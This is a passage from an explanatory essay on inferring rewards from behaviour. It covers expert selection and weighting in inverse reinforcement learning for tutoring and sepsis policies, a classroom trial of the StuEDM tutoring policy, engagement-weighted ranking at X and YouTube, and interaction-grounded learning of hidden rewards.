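### Who counts as an expert

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the people in the log are good at pursuing their goals, so Islam kept only students with a high learning gain, which left these 24. The measure divides students into thirds by pre-test score and again by post-test score. Students count as experts if they moved to a higher third or stayed in the top third.

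Selecting experts by test score assumes that the students wanted to learn, that they learned because of their choices in the tutor, and that those choices were close to the best available. A student who started in the top third may have stayed there whatever she chose, and 22 of the 53 experts in the EM-EDM study started there. Others may have moved up because they were unlucky on the pre-test. A student could also do well while mainly trying to finish quickly, in which case her choices are evidence that she valued speed. The selection also brings back the outcome-based reward that the method was supposed to make unnecessary, because test scores determine whose choices are used.

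The expert label is also inconsistent. Three studies in the dissertation apply the same measure to the same two semesters and find quite different numbers of experts.

| Study | Spring 2021 | Spring 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| EM-EDM | 24 of 67 | 29 of 61 |
| THEMES | 18 of 67 | 24 of 56 |
| HALIDE | 33 of 57 | 14 of 56 |

The number of experts in one semester fell from 29 to 14, possibly because the cut-offs are percentiles, which change with the set of students in the analysis. If so, whether a student counts as an expert depends partly on which other students are in the data.

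### Goals that change within a session

THEMES, which Islam's colleague Xi Yang designed, also lets goals change during a session. It cuts each session into stretches in which the student's situation follows a similar pattern, then uses EM-EDM to group the stretches instead of whole students. It then estimates a coarse reward for each combination of situation type and policy, and uses it to adjust the cuts so that stretches with consistent decisions stay together. The cycle repeats up to ten times.

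With 89 experts from four semesters, THEMES predicted 76.3% of choices in later semesters, compared with 70.5% for EM-EDM. Without the coarse reward, its accuracy was 74.5%, so most of the gain came from splitting the sessions. When Islam split the sessions but trained with plain EDM, accuracy was 63.8%, slightly below EDM on whole sessions.

Islam illustrates changing goals with two students. One stayed in a single type of situation throughout, while the other moved through six stretches covering four types. But these types describe situations, including the difficulty of the problem and the student's recent performance, and a fixed goal can call for different actions in different situations. A student who only wanted a high score might sensibly study examples at first and solve problems alone later. Better predictions therefore show that dividing up sessions is useful, but not that the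 students' goals changed.

### Learning from poor demonstrations

HALIDE keeps all students, because discarding everyone but the experts wastes most of the data, and weights their choices by learning gain. If $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which a student's gain exceeds the average, the weight is $1/(1+e^{-\alpha z})$. With $\alpha=3$, the value Islam later used for the classroom policy, a student one standard deviation above average gets a weight of 0.95, an average student gets 0.5, and a student one standard deviation below average gets 0.05. The weights affect only the training of the policies, not the grouping.

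On five semesters of data, HALIDE predicted 77.6% of choices. THEMES trained only on experts reached 72.4%, and a version of HALIDE that weighted all students equally reached 69.8%, so adding weaker students helped only when students were weighted differently. These figures are averages over four test periods, with standard deviations of about 7 points, and the differences between several of the methods were not statistically significant. In the hospital data, HALIDE outperformed the other methods on MIMIC, but on the smaller Christiana Care data set it did worse than a weighted method trained only on successful cases.

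Islam argues that the weights are not a reward, because they determine how much to trust a choice rather than what to aim for. In practice the difference is small, because a policy that mostly copies students with high gains will inherit any flaws in the measure of gain.

CCHAL weights each decision separately, on the assumption that most decisions in a session or a hospital stay matter little. The weight has two parts. The first uses a Gaussian process to spread the score for the whole sequence over its decisions, much like the tutoring group's earlier method. The second measures how differently successful and unsuccessful cases went at similar moments. For each moment in a patient's stay, CCHAL finds the 15 most similar moments among patients who did well and the 15 most similar among those who went into septic shock. If 12 of the first 15 and 3 of the second 15 received a treatment, the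 moment scores about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 12 in each set received it, the score is 0. The method multiplies the two parts, trains its policies on the successful cases, and fits a reward under which successful cases score higher than failures.

The comparison includes only patients who started with a similar risk of shock. But as in the sepsis studies, a moment can still look critical because the patient was getting worse rather than because of the decision.

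CCHAL beat THEMES on every measure for two hospital systems and the tutor, and roughly tied with it on MIMIC. Some margins were small. At Christiana Care, CCHAL scored 0.675 and THEMES 0.668 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed actions against false alarms. Two features of the procedure may also have inflated CCHAL's scores. Islam computed the first part of the weights once, before dividing the data into training and test sets, and the published algorithm returns the policy that did best on the test data. In one patient's record, CCHAL recommended treatment seven hours before the doctors gave it. Islam presents this as possible support for earlier intervention, but it also differs greatly from what the doctors did, which the method is meant to imitate, and nobody knows whether treatment at that point would have helped.

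### The StuEDM classroom trial

These results all measure how well a policy predicts choices. In spring 2026, Islam tested whether one such policy helps students learn. The policy, StuEDM, uses plain EDM with HALIDE's weights, trained on the choices of 244 students. The trial therefore did not test whether separate groups, changing goals or critical moments improve teaching.

Students in an undergraduate computer science course used the tutor as homework, and the format could vary on ten of the twelve problems. With StuEDM, students chose each format, but the tutor used the policy's choice instead when the two differed. StuCQL worked the same way, but its policy was trained with CQL on the logs of 2,716 students to maximise test gains. In the third condition, the tutor picked each format at random without asking the student. Islam calls this condition "Expert" because experts had designed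 the three formats.

| | Random | StuCQL | StuEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students assigned | 28 | 43 | 43 |
| Students who finished | 26 | 39 | 39 |
| Left after removing perfect pre-tests | 16 | 27 | 26 |
| Added from spring 2025 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| **Students analysed** | 27 | 27 | 26 |
| Post-test score | 0.846 | 0.842 | 0.908 |
| Score on new versions of familiar problems | 0.885 | 0.888 | 0.948 |
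| Normalised gain | 0.331 | 0.485 | 0.685 |
| Normalised gain on familiar problems | 0.600 | 0.676 | 0.829 |
| Gain with square root | 0.169 | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Hours in the tutor | 1.44 | 1.11 | 1.52 |

The normalised gain divides a student's improvement by the most she could have improved. The last gain in the table divides by the square root of that amount, as in the earlier tutoring studies. All three groups improved significantly from pre-test to post-test.

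Removing students with perfect pre-tests left 16 in the random group. To match the size of the StuCQL group, Islam added 11 students, drawn at random from the 35 who were eligible in the same condition a year earlier. Using all 35 would have made the estimate more precise and kept it from depending on which students were drawn. Pre-test scores and time in the tutor did not differ significantly between the two years. But the other two groups contain only students from 2026, so other differences between the years could still affect comparisons with the random group.

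StuEDM had the highest average on every learning measure, but no test across all three groups was significant. Islam also ran one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage for StuEDM. The table gives the $p$-values.

| Measure | All three groups | StuEDM vs random, one-sided | StuEDM vs StuCQL, one-sided | StuEDM vs both, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-test score | 0.084 | 0.017 | 0.048 | 0.051 |
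| Score on familiar problems | 0.204 | 0.056 | 0.067 | 0.038 |
| Normalised gain | 0.099 | 0.016 | 0.111 | 0.027 |
| Normalised gain on familiar problems | 0.196 | 0.038 | 0.117 | 0.045 |
| Gain with square root | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0.114 | 0.026 |

For the post-test score, all of these tests except the last adjust for the pre-test. Two-sided tests would double the one-sided p-values. StuEDM would then still significantly outperform the random group on three of the five measures, but not StuCQL on any. The five measures overlap because they all come from the pre-test and post-test, so significant results on several of them are not independent confirmations.

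Average normalised gain is also sensitive to outliers. The lowest gain in the random group was $-3$, equivalent to a student's score dropping from 0.9 to 0.6. Without that student, the group's average would rise from 0.331 to about 0.46, close to StuCQL's, and its gap to StuEDM would shrink by about a third. Raw post-test scores are less sensitive to such cases, and on those StuEDM led both other groups by about 6 points out of 100.

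StuEDM's results may simply come from having students solve most problems alone. Among the 39 students who finished in each group, StuEDM overruled 110 of 390 choices (28.2%) and StuCQL overruled 260 (66.7%), which Islam takes as evidence that StuEDM respects students' autonomy more. But StuEDM accepted 231 of the 240 choices to solve a problem alone and only 3 of the 65 choices to work with the tutor. Its students ended up solving 82% of the problems alone. A rule that always made students solve problems alone would have overruled 38% of the same choices and might have taught them just as well. StuCQL gave worked examples 77% of the time and never allowed joint work.

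This may also explain the time difference. Islam interprets the extra 25 minutes compared with StuCQL ($p=0.008$) as a sign of engagement, but solving a problem usually takes longer than reading a solution. The trial had no group that always solved problems alone and no group whose choices the tutor always accepted, so it can't show whether StuEDM helped by intervening at the right moments, by making students practise more, or just by letting them choose.

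The policies also seem to have changed what students chose. On the first open problem, the groups were similar: 51% of students under StuEDM and 56% under StuCQL wanted to solve it alone. On the other nine, this share rose to 63% under StuEDM and fell to 42% under StuCQL, where requests for worked examples went up. Each group had moved towards the format its policy favoured. Goals inferred from these logs would therefore partly reflect what the policy had taught students to ask for.

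## Recommender systems and rewards built from clicks and viewing time

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show each user. Platforms record far more choices than schools or hospitals do, but they seldom find out whether a user was glad to have seen something. They use engagement instead, meaning anything a user does with an item, such as clicking on it, replying or watching to the end.

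### How a platform turns actions into one number

For every post it could show, the system predicts the probability $p_k$ that this user will take each action $k$. It then ranks the posts by a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}=\sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

In reinforcement learning terms, the immediate reward for showing a post is the total weight of the actions the user takes, and the score is the expected value of that reward. The platform estimates the probabilities from data but has to choose the weights.

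The social network X published the code of its current ranking system on January 19, 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. A model based on Grok, the company's language model, replaced many hand-written rules. PPC Land lists 15 actions that the model predicts, including likes, replies, reposts and time spent on a post, as well as negative actions such as blocking, muting and reporting. In a description updated in May 2026, X defines the final score as a weighted combination of these predictions. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes similar formulas at other companies, based on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. The full formulas often have hundreds of further terms.

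Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and the system is choosing between two posts.

| Post | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a new park | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Angry post about a politician | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.85 |

The order of the posts reverses once a reply counts for more than 3 likes, although the user and the posts are the same. Negative signals such as reports may not restore the original order. If 2 users in 1,000 would report the angry post and nobody would report the photo, a report would need a weight of $-240$ to cancel the angry post's lead in the last column.

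The weight of 27 comes from code that Twitter, as X was then called, released in 2023. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) says that the company weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like as much as half a retweet, which would make a reply worth 54 likes. Outsiders can't recompute today's rankings from the newer code because, as Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* points out, X did not release the training data or the final model.

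In 2021, Facebook changed its weights for political posts so that being likely to attract comments or shares no longer raised their ranking. In the example, this would cut the angry post's score to 0.04 and put the photo back on top.

Platforms want to find the weights that bring the most users back over the long run, but Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to do this. Experiments must be large and long, so a company can try only a few combinations of weights. Ordinary logs cover more combinations, but people who reply a lot differ from other users in ways that also affect whether they return.

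### YouTube's reinforcement learning system

Ranking by score accounts only for the user's reaction to each post. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube system that also counted what happened afterwards. Each action was a video chosen from millions, and the reward reflected user activity such as clicks and watch time. The system added up these rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours and raised the probability of recommendations with high totals.

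A video that YouTube recommended but the user did not click on received a reward of zero. This is another case in which a zero replaces a missing measurement, since the user may have disliked the title or planned to watch the video the next day.

The logs came from older recommenders, which had shown some videos much more than others. Suppose they showed video A 90% of the time and video B 10% of the time, and that A earns an average reward of 1 and B an average of 3. Without a correction, training settles on showing each video in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old system showed it. A's share is then

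$$\frac{0.9\times1}{0.9\times1+0.1\times3}=0.75$$

so the worse video still gets three quarters of the recommendations. Chen and colleagues corrected for this with importance weights. They had to estimate the behaviour policy from the logs, because several systems had produced them and some always made the same choice in a given situation. To keep the estimates stable, they used only the ratio for the current recommendation, left out the ratios for later ones, and capped it at $e^3\approx20$. When they raised the cap to $e^5\approx148$, viewing time fell by 0.52%, possibly because the system learned too much from a few lucky recommendations. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the method by multiplying ratios over several steps.

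YouTube shows a page of videos, but the standard correction concentrates almost all the probability on a single best video. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each update by $K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$, where $\pi$ is the video's current probability and $K$ was 16. The factor is about 13.8 for a video with a probability of 0.01 and 0.08 for one with a probability of 0.3, so training largely stops promoting a video that is already likely to appear and leaves room for others.

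In live tests, the basic correction did not significantly change viewing time, but users watched 0.53% more videos, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign of more enjoyment. The change for whole pages raised viewing time by 0.85% and reduced the number of videos watched by 0.16%, which they also call an improvement. Each interpretation is plausible, but together they show how easy it is to read results favourably when nobody has measured enjoyment. These tests also can't be used to judge whether the reward was good, because both recommenders in each test were trained on the same reward.

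### When a longer session is worth less

Treating engagement as a reward assumes, as inverse reinforcement learning does, that people choose what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines what happens when this assumption fails. It models a platform that has no profit motive and is designed only to help its users. The assumption fails because users act against their own preferences, like a party guest who keeps eating crisps while hoping that the host will take the bowl away.

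In the model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability $p$, and if it does, the user continues automatically. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self remains interested after each item with probability $q$, and while it is interested, an item is worth $\bar v$ to it on average. Each item also takes time the user could have spent on something else worth $W$. Once the reflective self loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user can leave only when the impulsive self doesn't want another.

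A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, each with a net value of $\bar v-W$. The second lasts $p/(1-p)$ items, each with a net value of $-W$. The expected benefit $B$ and number of items $T$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[B]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self does not open the app, and both quantities are zero. The table uses $\bar v=1.5$, $W=1$ and $q=0.9$.

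| Chance that an item triggers the impulse ($p$) | Items per session | Benefit per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that can change only $p$ and aims for the longest sessions will choose $5/6$, where the user gets nothing from her visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the choice of $p$ that maximizes session length leaves the user with nothing for any values of the other quantities, as long as the content is worth visiting for at $p=0$. If the platform raises $p$ slightly further, the user quits, so in its data, engagement will rise steadily and then suddenly collapse.

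Sessions can also get longer because the content is better. If $p$ stays at 0 and the reflective self's interest lasts for 15 items instead of 10, the session is as long as in the fourth row, but the benefit is 7.5 rather than 0. Someone who sees only session length can't tell the two cases apart.

More tempting content can be better for users if it is also more enjoyable. Suppose that the average value of an item rises with temptation, as $\bar v=1.5+0.4p$. The benefit then grows from 5 at $p=0$ to 6 at $p=0.5$, and falls to 0 at about $p=0.9$, where sessions are longest, at almost 19 items. Engagement and benefit therefore rise together only until $p=0.5$, after which benefit falls as engagement keeps rising. For the same reason, a feature such as autoplay could help or harm users, depending on the content it plays.

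The model makes two debatable assumptions. It counts only the reflective self's preferences as the user's own, although some people may be glad that an impulse kept them watching. It also assumes that users know roughly what a visit will be worth. Someone who always wrongly expects to stop after ten items may keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off, so the model could predict that people quit sooner than they do.

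### An audit of Twitter's feed

Researchers can partly test whether people's clicks differ from what they want on reflection. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension in February 2023. The extension hid the page while it copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

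A chronological feed already reflects whom a person chose to follow, so any difference between it and the engagement feed comes from the ranking, which may also add accounts the person doesn't follow. The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
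| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

In Twitter's own earlier experiments, people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed. Participants in the audit liked its selection only slightly more than the chronological feed's overall, and they liked its political tweets less. The divergence that Kleinberg and colleagues describe therefore seems real for politics, but the results don't support the claim that engagement ranking generally gives people what they don't want.

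The audit recorded each feed at only one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Lasting effects on political attitudes are also uncertain. Milli and colleagues cite large experiments on Facebook and Instagram that changed people's feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on how they felt about the other political side.

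Epstein and colleagues reached a similar result with newer data from 715 American users of X, collected in September and October 2024. They asked participants how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature, and had a language model label which values each post expressed. Posts from followed accounts tended to express the values that users held, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But the values that the ranking favoured correlated negatively with users' own, at $-0.15$ overall and $-0.23$ among Democrats. For Republicans the correlation was close to zero, and in a second study it was slightly positive.

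The researchers suspect that replies are the cause. People liked and reposted things that matched their values, but the things they replied to matched much less well, probably because people often reply to disagree. A system that counts a reply as 27 likes would then show a user more of what she objects to, and she would reply more, giving the system more replies to learn from. The evidence about replies is thin, since it comes from 961 actions by 149 people, of which only 6.8%, or about 65, would be replies. X has since replaced the ranking system, so neither audit describes the current one.

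### What happens if users get what they ask for

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets she most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 she had rated, with ties broken at random. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed, and it made readers happier. A reader who dislikes a tweet may also judge its author to be angrier, which would exaggerate the difference, but GPT-4's labels broadly agreed with the readers' judgements of the tweets.

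The feed based on what readers said they wanted was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It was less hostile because it left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. Readers' opinions of each side were much the same after either feed. A reward based on what people say they want can therefore cut them off from political opponents, and people who dislike being insulted do not necessarily want less hostility overall.

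These drawbacks may partly reflect the small pool of tweets. About half of the candidates came from the engagement ranking, so the pool may have had no polite posts from the other side for readers who would have welcomed them. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained much less hostility to the other side and did not increase readers' exposure to their own side. That rule adds a goal that the designers chose and users had not asked for.

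In a two-month experiment reported by Northwestern University (2026), researchers compared an engagement feed and a chronological feed with a third that ranked extremely frequent posters and posts likely to be toxic lower, and posts likely to lead to constructive dialogue higher. With the third feed, participants saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much. The researchers measured enjoyment with weekly surveys, which are better evidence of users' experience than viewing time, but the researchers themselves chose what to promote.

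### Why platforms still rely on behaviour

Asking users is slow and gives little data. Platforms show survey questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" for only a small fraction of posts, and many users ignore them. To use the answers in ranking, a platform must predict how everyone else would have answered. One company at the workshop told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. Predictions may also be more accurate for some subjects than others, such as for cats than for politics. Five of the seven platforms still used such surveys alongside engagement.

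Survey answers can also be less truthful than clicks. A user may say she wants more foreign news because it seems the respectable answer, then skip every article about it. Milli and colleagues point out that economists have traditionally trusted choices more than stated preferences for this reason. On the two-selves view, though, skipping the articles could be the impulse. A researcher needs other evidence to tell which explanation is right, such as whether she follows a foreign newspaper or saves articles to read later.

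People at the workshop generally found that actions requiring more effort or intention, such as saving a post, following its author or writing a long comment, were better than clicks at predicting whether users would come back. The results on replies suggest that this rule has limits, because writing an angry reply also takes effort. A platform would probably do better to distinguish between kinds of replies than to give them all a high weight.

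The best evidence for engagement ranking comes from experiments in which platforms removed it. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed for three months, and time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Several companies also found that users without engagement ranking were less likely to keep using the platform, with effects lasting months or years. This is hard to explain if engagement ranking mostly makes people scroll against their will.

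However, these experiments compared chronological feeds with complete ranking systems, which filter for quality as well as predict engagement. On Facebook, the chronological feed increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70%, so some of the ranking systems' advantage may come from the filters. Facebook's internal analyses also suggest this, since posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be of low quality.

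### Return visits as a longer-term signal

Retention is the rate at which people keep coming back to a platform. Returning is closer to a deliberate choice than clicking is, because someone who opens an app is not yet in the middle of a feed. Retention's main practical advantage is that it can reveal changes that look good for only a few weeks.

Cunningham and colleagues collected several examples. In 2012, YouTube began optimising for watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but more users came back in the long run. When YouTube later demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group that still had the old ranking.

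Facebook ran the opposite test by removing some quality terms, mainly those against clickbait and pages built to show advertisements, for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Experiments before a feature launch usually last one or two weeks, so in both cases they would probably have favoured the ranking that turned out worse. A reward that adds up viewing over 4 to 10 hours has the same problem.

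Retention is much harder to learn from than clicks because it arrives late and is a single aggregate reward for hundreds of recommendations. Platforms mostly use it to judge a finished ranking system or to choose weights, and still rank by predicted clicks, likes and viewing time.

Return visits are also an imperfect measure of benefit. People may return out of habit, or because their friends are there. In the two-selves model, the user in the table keeps opening the app while her benefit falls from 5 to 1, and stops only when it would become negative. The platform could tell from her absence that it had gone too far, but not that it had been making her worse off for some time.

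### When the recommender changes what people want

Recommendations can also change people's tastes, so a platform may infer its reward from clicks that its own recommendations partly caused. Suppose a user watches 10 minutes a day when the app offers cooking videos. When it offers celebrity gossip, she watches only 4 minutes a day at first, but after ten days she gets used to it and watches 20. A recommender that maximises each day's viewing separately will keep offering cooking, because 10 is more than 4. One that maximises viewing over 30 days will choose gossip, because $10\times4+20\times20=440$ minutes is more than the 300 from cooking. Valued at her original tastes, the month of gossip was worth only $30\times4=120$ minutes. But anyone who infers her preferences from the last 20 days will conclude, and she might agree, that she likes gossip very much.

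The change need not be harmful. Someone who had discovered chess as a hobby, and watched lessons instead of gossip, would have the same viewing times, so we can't use viewing time to tell a harmful change from a harmless one.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied the problem with simulated users, whose real preferences the researchers could observe. The users chose items with the exponential model standard in inverse reinforcement learning, and their preferences drifted towards whatever they expected the system to offer. The researchers scored each policy's recommendations separately by the preferences users had at the time, by those they started with, and by those they would have developed with random recommendations.

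| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the other two scores added to the reward | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term policy earned the most engagement by shifting users to tastes that were easier to satisfy. Its later recommendations had no value when judged by users' initial preferences. The short-sighted policy had the same effect to a smaller degree, so a short horizon reduces the problem without removing it. The last policy did well on the two extra scores because it was trained on them, but its engagement was moderately lower.

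Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that changing users' tastes would increase the recommender's reward. Users chose more predictably when they had certain tastes, so the recommender gained by shifting them toward those tastes. The experiment therefore shows that the incentive can arise and that an ordinary learning algorithm will act on it, but not how often this happens on real platforms. The two standards of comparison are also rough, because keeping people at their initial preferences would stop them from discovering anything new, and a feed of random posts also influences people.

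In practice, a platform would have to detect changes in users' preferences from logs. Carroll and colleagues trained a network on records of which items users saw and which they chose. The network estimates a user's current preferences from her history and can simulate how they would develop under an untried policy. The method needs a sufficiently accurate model of how preferences lead to choices, and logs from varied policies. In the simulation, the network's estimates ranked the policies correctly. But when the researchers trained the long-term policy inside the network's simulation, the estimated sum of the policy's three scores was 7.17, while the true figure was 3.36. For the policy with the extra terms, the estimate was nearly right (15.15 against 15.52). The error was largest for the policy that changed users' preferences most, perhaps because it led them to tastes that were rare in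 the logs.

A change in what users click on does not prove that their tastes have changed, because people can click only on what they see. If the app offers more gossip, clicks on gossip will rise even if nobody's taste has changed. Tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the app. Users who dislike a new feed may leave, so the users as a group will seem to like it more.

A platform could separate these effects by randomly assigning users to two recommenders for a month, then showing both groups the same mixture of videos for a day. Suppose the first group picks gossip 70% of the time from equal numbers of gossip and cooking videos, and the second group picks it 40% of the time. Under the exponential model, the inferred reward for gossip relative to cooking is $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$ in the first group and $\log(0.4/0.6)\approx-0.41$ in the second. Since the groups started out alike,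 the recommenders must have caused the difference, provided few people left. The classroom trial of StuEDM contained a crude version of this comparison, because students who had worked under different policies came to ask for different formats. A log from a single recommender has no second group, so a platform that infers its reward from such a log can't tell how much of the preference existed before users saw the recommendations.

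## Decoding a hidden reward from users' reactions

Recommender platforms set by hand how much a reply or a like counts. In interaction-grounded learning, the system instead learns from experience which reactions mean approval, while also learning which actions earn it. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021), Xie, Langford and colleagues had in mind devices such as a smart speaker that learns how its owner shows pleasure or annoyance, or a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user's signals.

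### Learning the code and the policy together

In each round, the system observes a situation $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reaction $y$, such as a word, a gesture or a brain signal. The user is either satisfied ($r=1$) or not ($r=0$), but the system never observes $r$. It has to find a good policy $\pi$ and a decoder $\psi$ that estimates the reward from each reaction as a number between 0 and 1.

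Simply maximising the decoded reward would fail, because a decoder that scores every reaction as 1 would always win. Xie and colleagues therefore maximise the advantage over a policy known to be bad, usually random choice:

$$\max_{\pi,\psi}\;V(\pi,\psi)-V(\pi_{\text{bad}},\psi)$$

Here $V(\pi,\psi)$ is the average decoded reward under policy $\pi$. If reactions depend only on whether the user is satisfied, this difference equals

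$$\big(V(\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,\Delta\psi,\qquad \Delta\psi=\mathbb{E}[\psi(y)\mid r=1]-\mathbb{E}[\psi(y)\mid r=0]$$

where $V(\pi)$ is how often the policy really satisfies the user and $\Delta\psi$ measures how well the decoder separates the two cases.

Suppose a smart speaker has five playlists. Its owner wants jazz in the morning and piano in the evening, and dislikes anything else at those times. She says "mm" when she is pleased and "hah" when she isn't, but the speaker has no information about what either sound means. Choosing a playlist at random pleases her 20% of the time.

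| Decoder | Best policy for this decoder | Decoded reward | Decoded reward of random choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mm" = 1, "hah" = 0 | Jazz in the morning, piano in the evening | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| "mm" = 0, "hah" = 1 | Anything else | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Both = 1 | Any policy | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The correct decoder wins because "mm" is rare under random choice but common under the right policy. Rarity alone is not enough. If the owner sneezes in one round out of fifty whatever is playing, a decoder that counts sneezes as approval gains nothing, because no policy can make them more common.

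In a test with handwritten digits, the system guessed which digit an image showed and received a picture of a 1 if it was right or of a 0 if it was wrong. After 60,000 random guesses, it named 82.2% of digits correctly. A similar learner that received the real reward reached 85.6%, and one trained on the correct labels reached 90.6%.

Sorting the reactions into two groups by appearance would also have solved this task. But Xie and colleagues construct ten variants in which a right guess produces a picture of one particular digit and a wrong guess produces any of the other nine. Under random guessing, all ten digits are equally common in every variant, so the system can learn which digit means "right" only by relating reactions to its actions.

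### When users are usually pleased

The speaker's data also fit the opposite explanation, in which the owner likes everything except jazz in the morning and piano in the evening, and "hah" means she approves. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, point out that reactions are always identical under two such explanations. Inferring goals from choices has the same problem with reversed rewards.

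The 2021 method rules out the mirror image by assuming that random choice is bad enough. For the best policy $\pi^*$ and the best decoder $\psi^*$, it requires

$$\big(V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,\Delta\psi^*\ge V(\pi_{\text{bad}})+\eta$$

for some $\eta>0$. With a perfect decoder ($\Delta\psi^*=1$), the best policy must satisfy the user more than twice as often as random choice does. With $\Delta\psi^*=0.5$, it must do so more than three times as often. A system with only two actions can never meet the condition, because random choice picks the better action half the time.

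Suppose the owner enjoys four of the five playlists at any time of day. Random choice pleases her 80% of the time, so the correct decoder has an advantage over random choice of only $1-0.8=0.2$, while the inverted one has $1-0.2=0.8$. The speaker will therefore treat every complaint as praise and play the one playlist she dislikes, and more data will not correct the error.

Even when the condition holds, learning is slow if the margin $\eta$ is small, because the number of random trials needed grows as $1/\eta^2$. If random choices please the owner 40% of the time instead of 20%, $\eta$ falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the speaker needs nine times as many trials. The condition is plausible for a recommender with millions of videos, most of which would bore any given user, but much less plausible for a tutor choosing among three sensible ways to present a problem.

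### When the same reaction means different things

The 2021 method also assumes that, given whether the user is satisfied, her reaction is independent of the situation and the action ($y\perp(s,a)\mid r$). This is often unrealistic. For example, if a system displays a number and records the user's brain activity, the recording will partly reflect which number she saw.

In an example from the 2022 paper, a user thinks of a number from 1 to 10 and the system displays a guess. The user reacts with the displayed number if the guess is wrong and the next number up if it is right, with 1 following 10. Always guessing right and guessing at random both produce all ten reactions equally often, so the correct policy has zero advantage over random guessing under every decoder. A system that always displays 1 gets the reaction "1" in 90% of rounds, compared with 10% under random guessing. A decoder that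 treats "1" as approval therefore gives this useless policy an advantage of 0.8.

To fix this, Xie and colleagues learn a separate decoder for each action. The reward decoded from the user's reaction must agree with a reward predicted from the situation, and must agree better when the reaction and situation come from the same round than when they come from different rounds. A decoder that swaps success and failure can also meet these conditions, so for each action the designers also need a policy under which that action is known to succeed clearly less, or clearly more, than half the time.

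This version still assumes that all users react alike. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption but brings back another. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) illustrates the idea with a dog that wags its tail in excitement and a cat that wags its tail in outrage.

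| Version | Assumption | What it means for a recommender |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $y\perp(s,a)\mid r$ | All users react alike to all content |
| 2022 | $y\perp s\mid a,r$ | Reactions may differ between items but not between users |
| Personalised | $y\perp a\mid s,r$ | Each user may react differently, but in the same way to all content |

### Satisfied, indifferent and dissatisfied users

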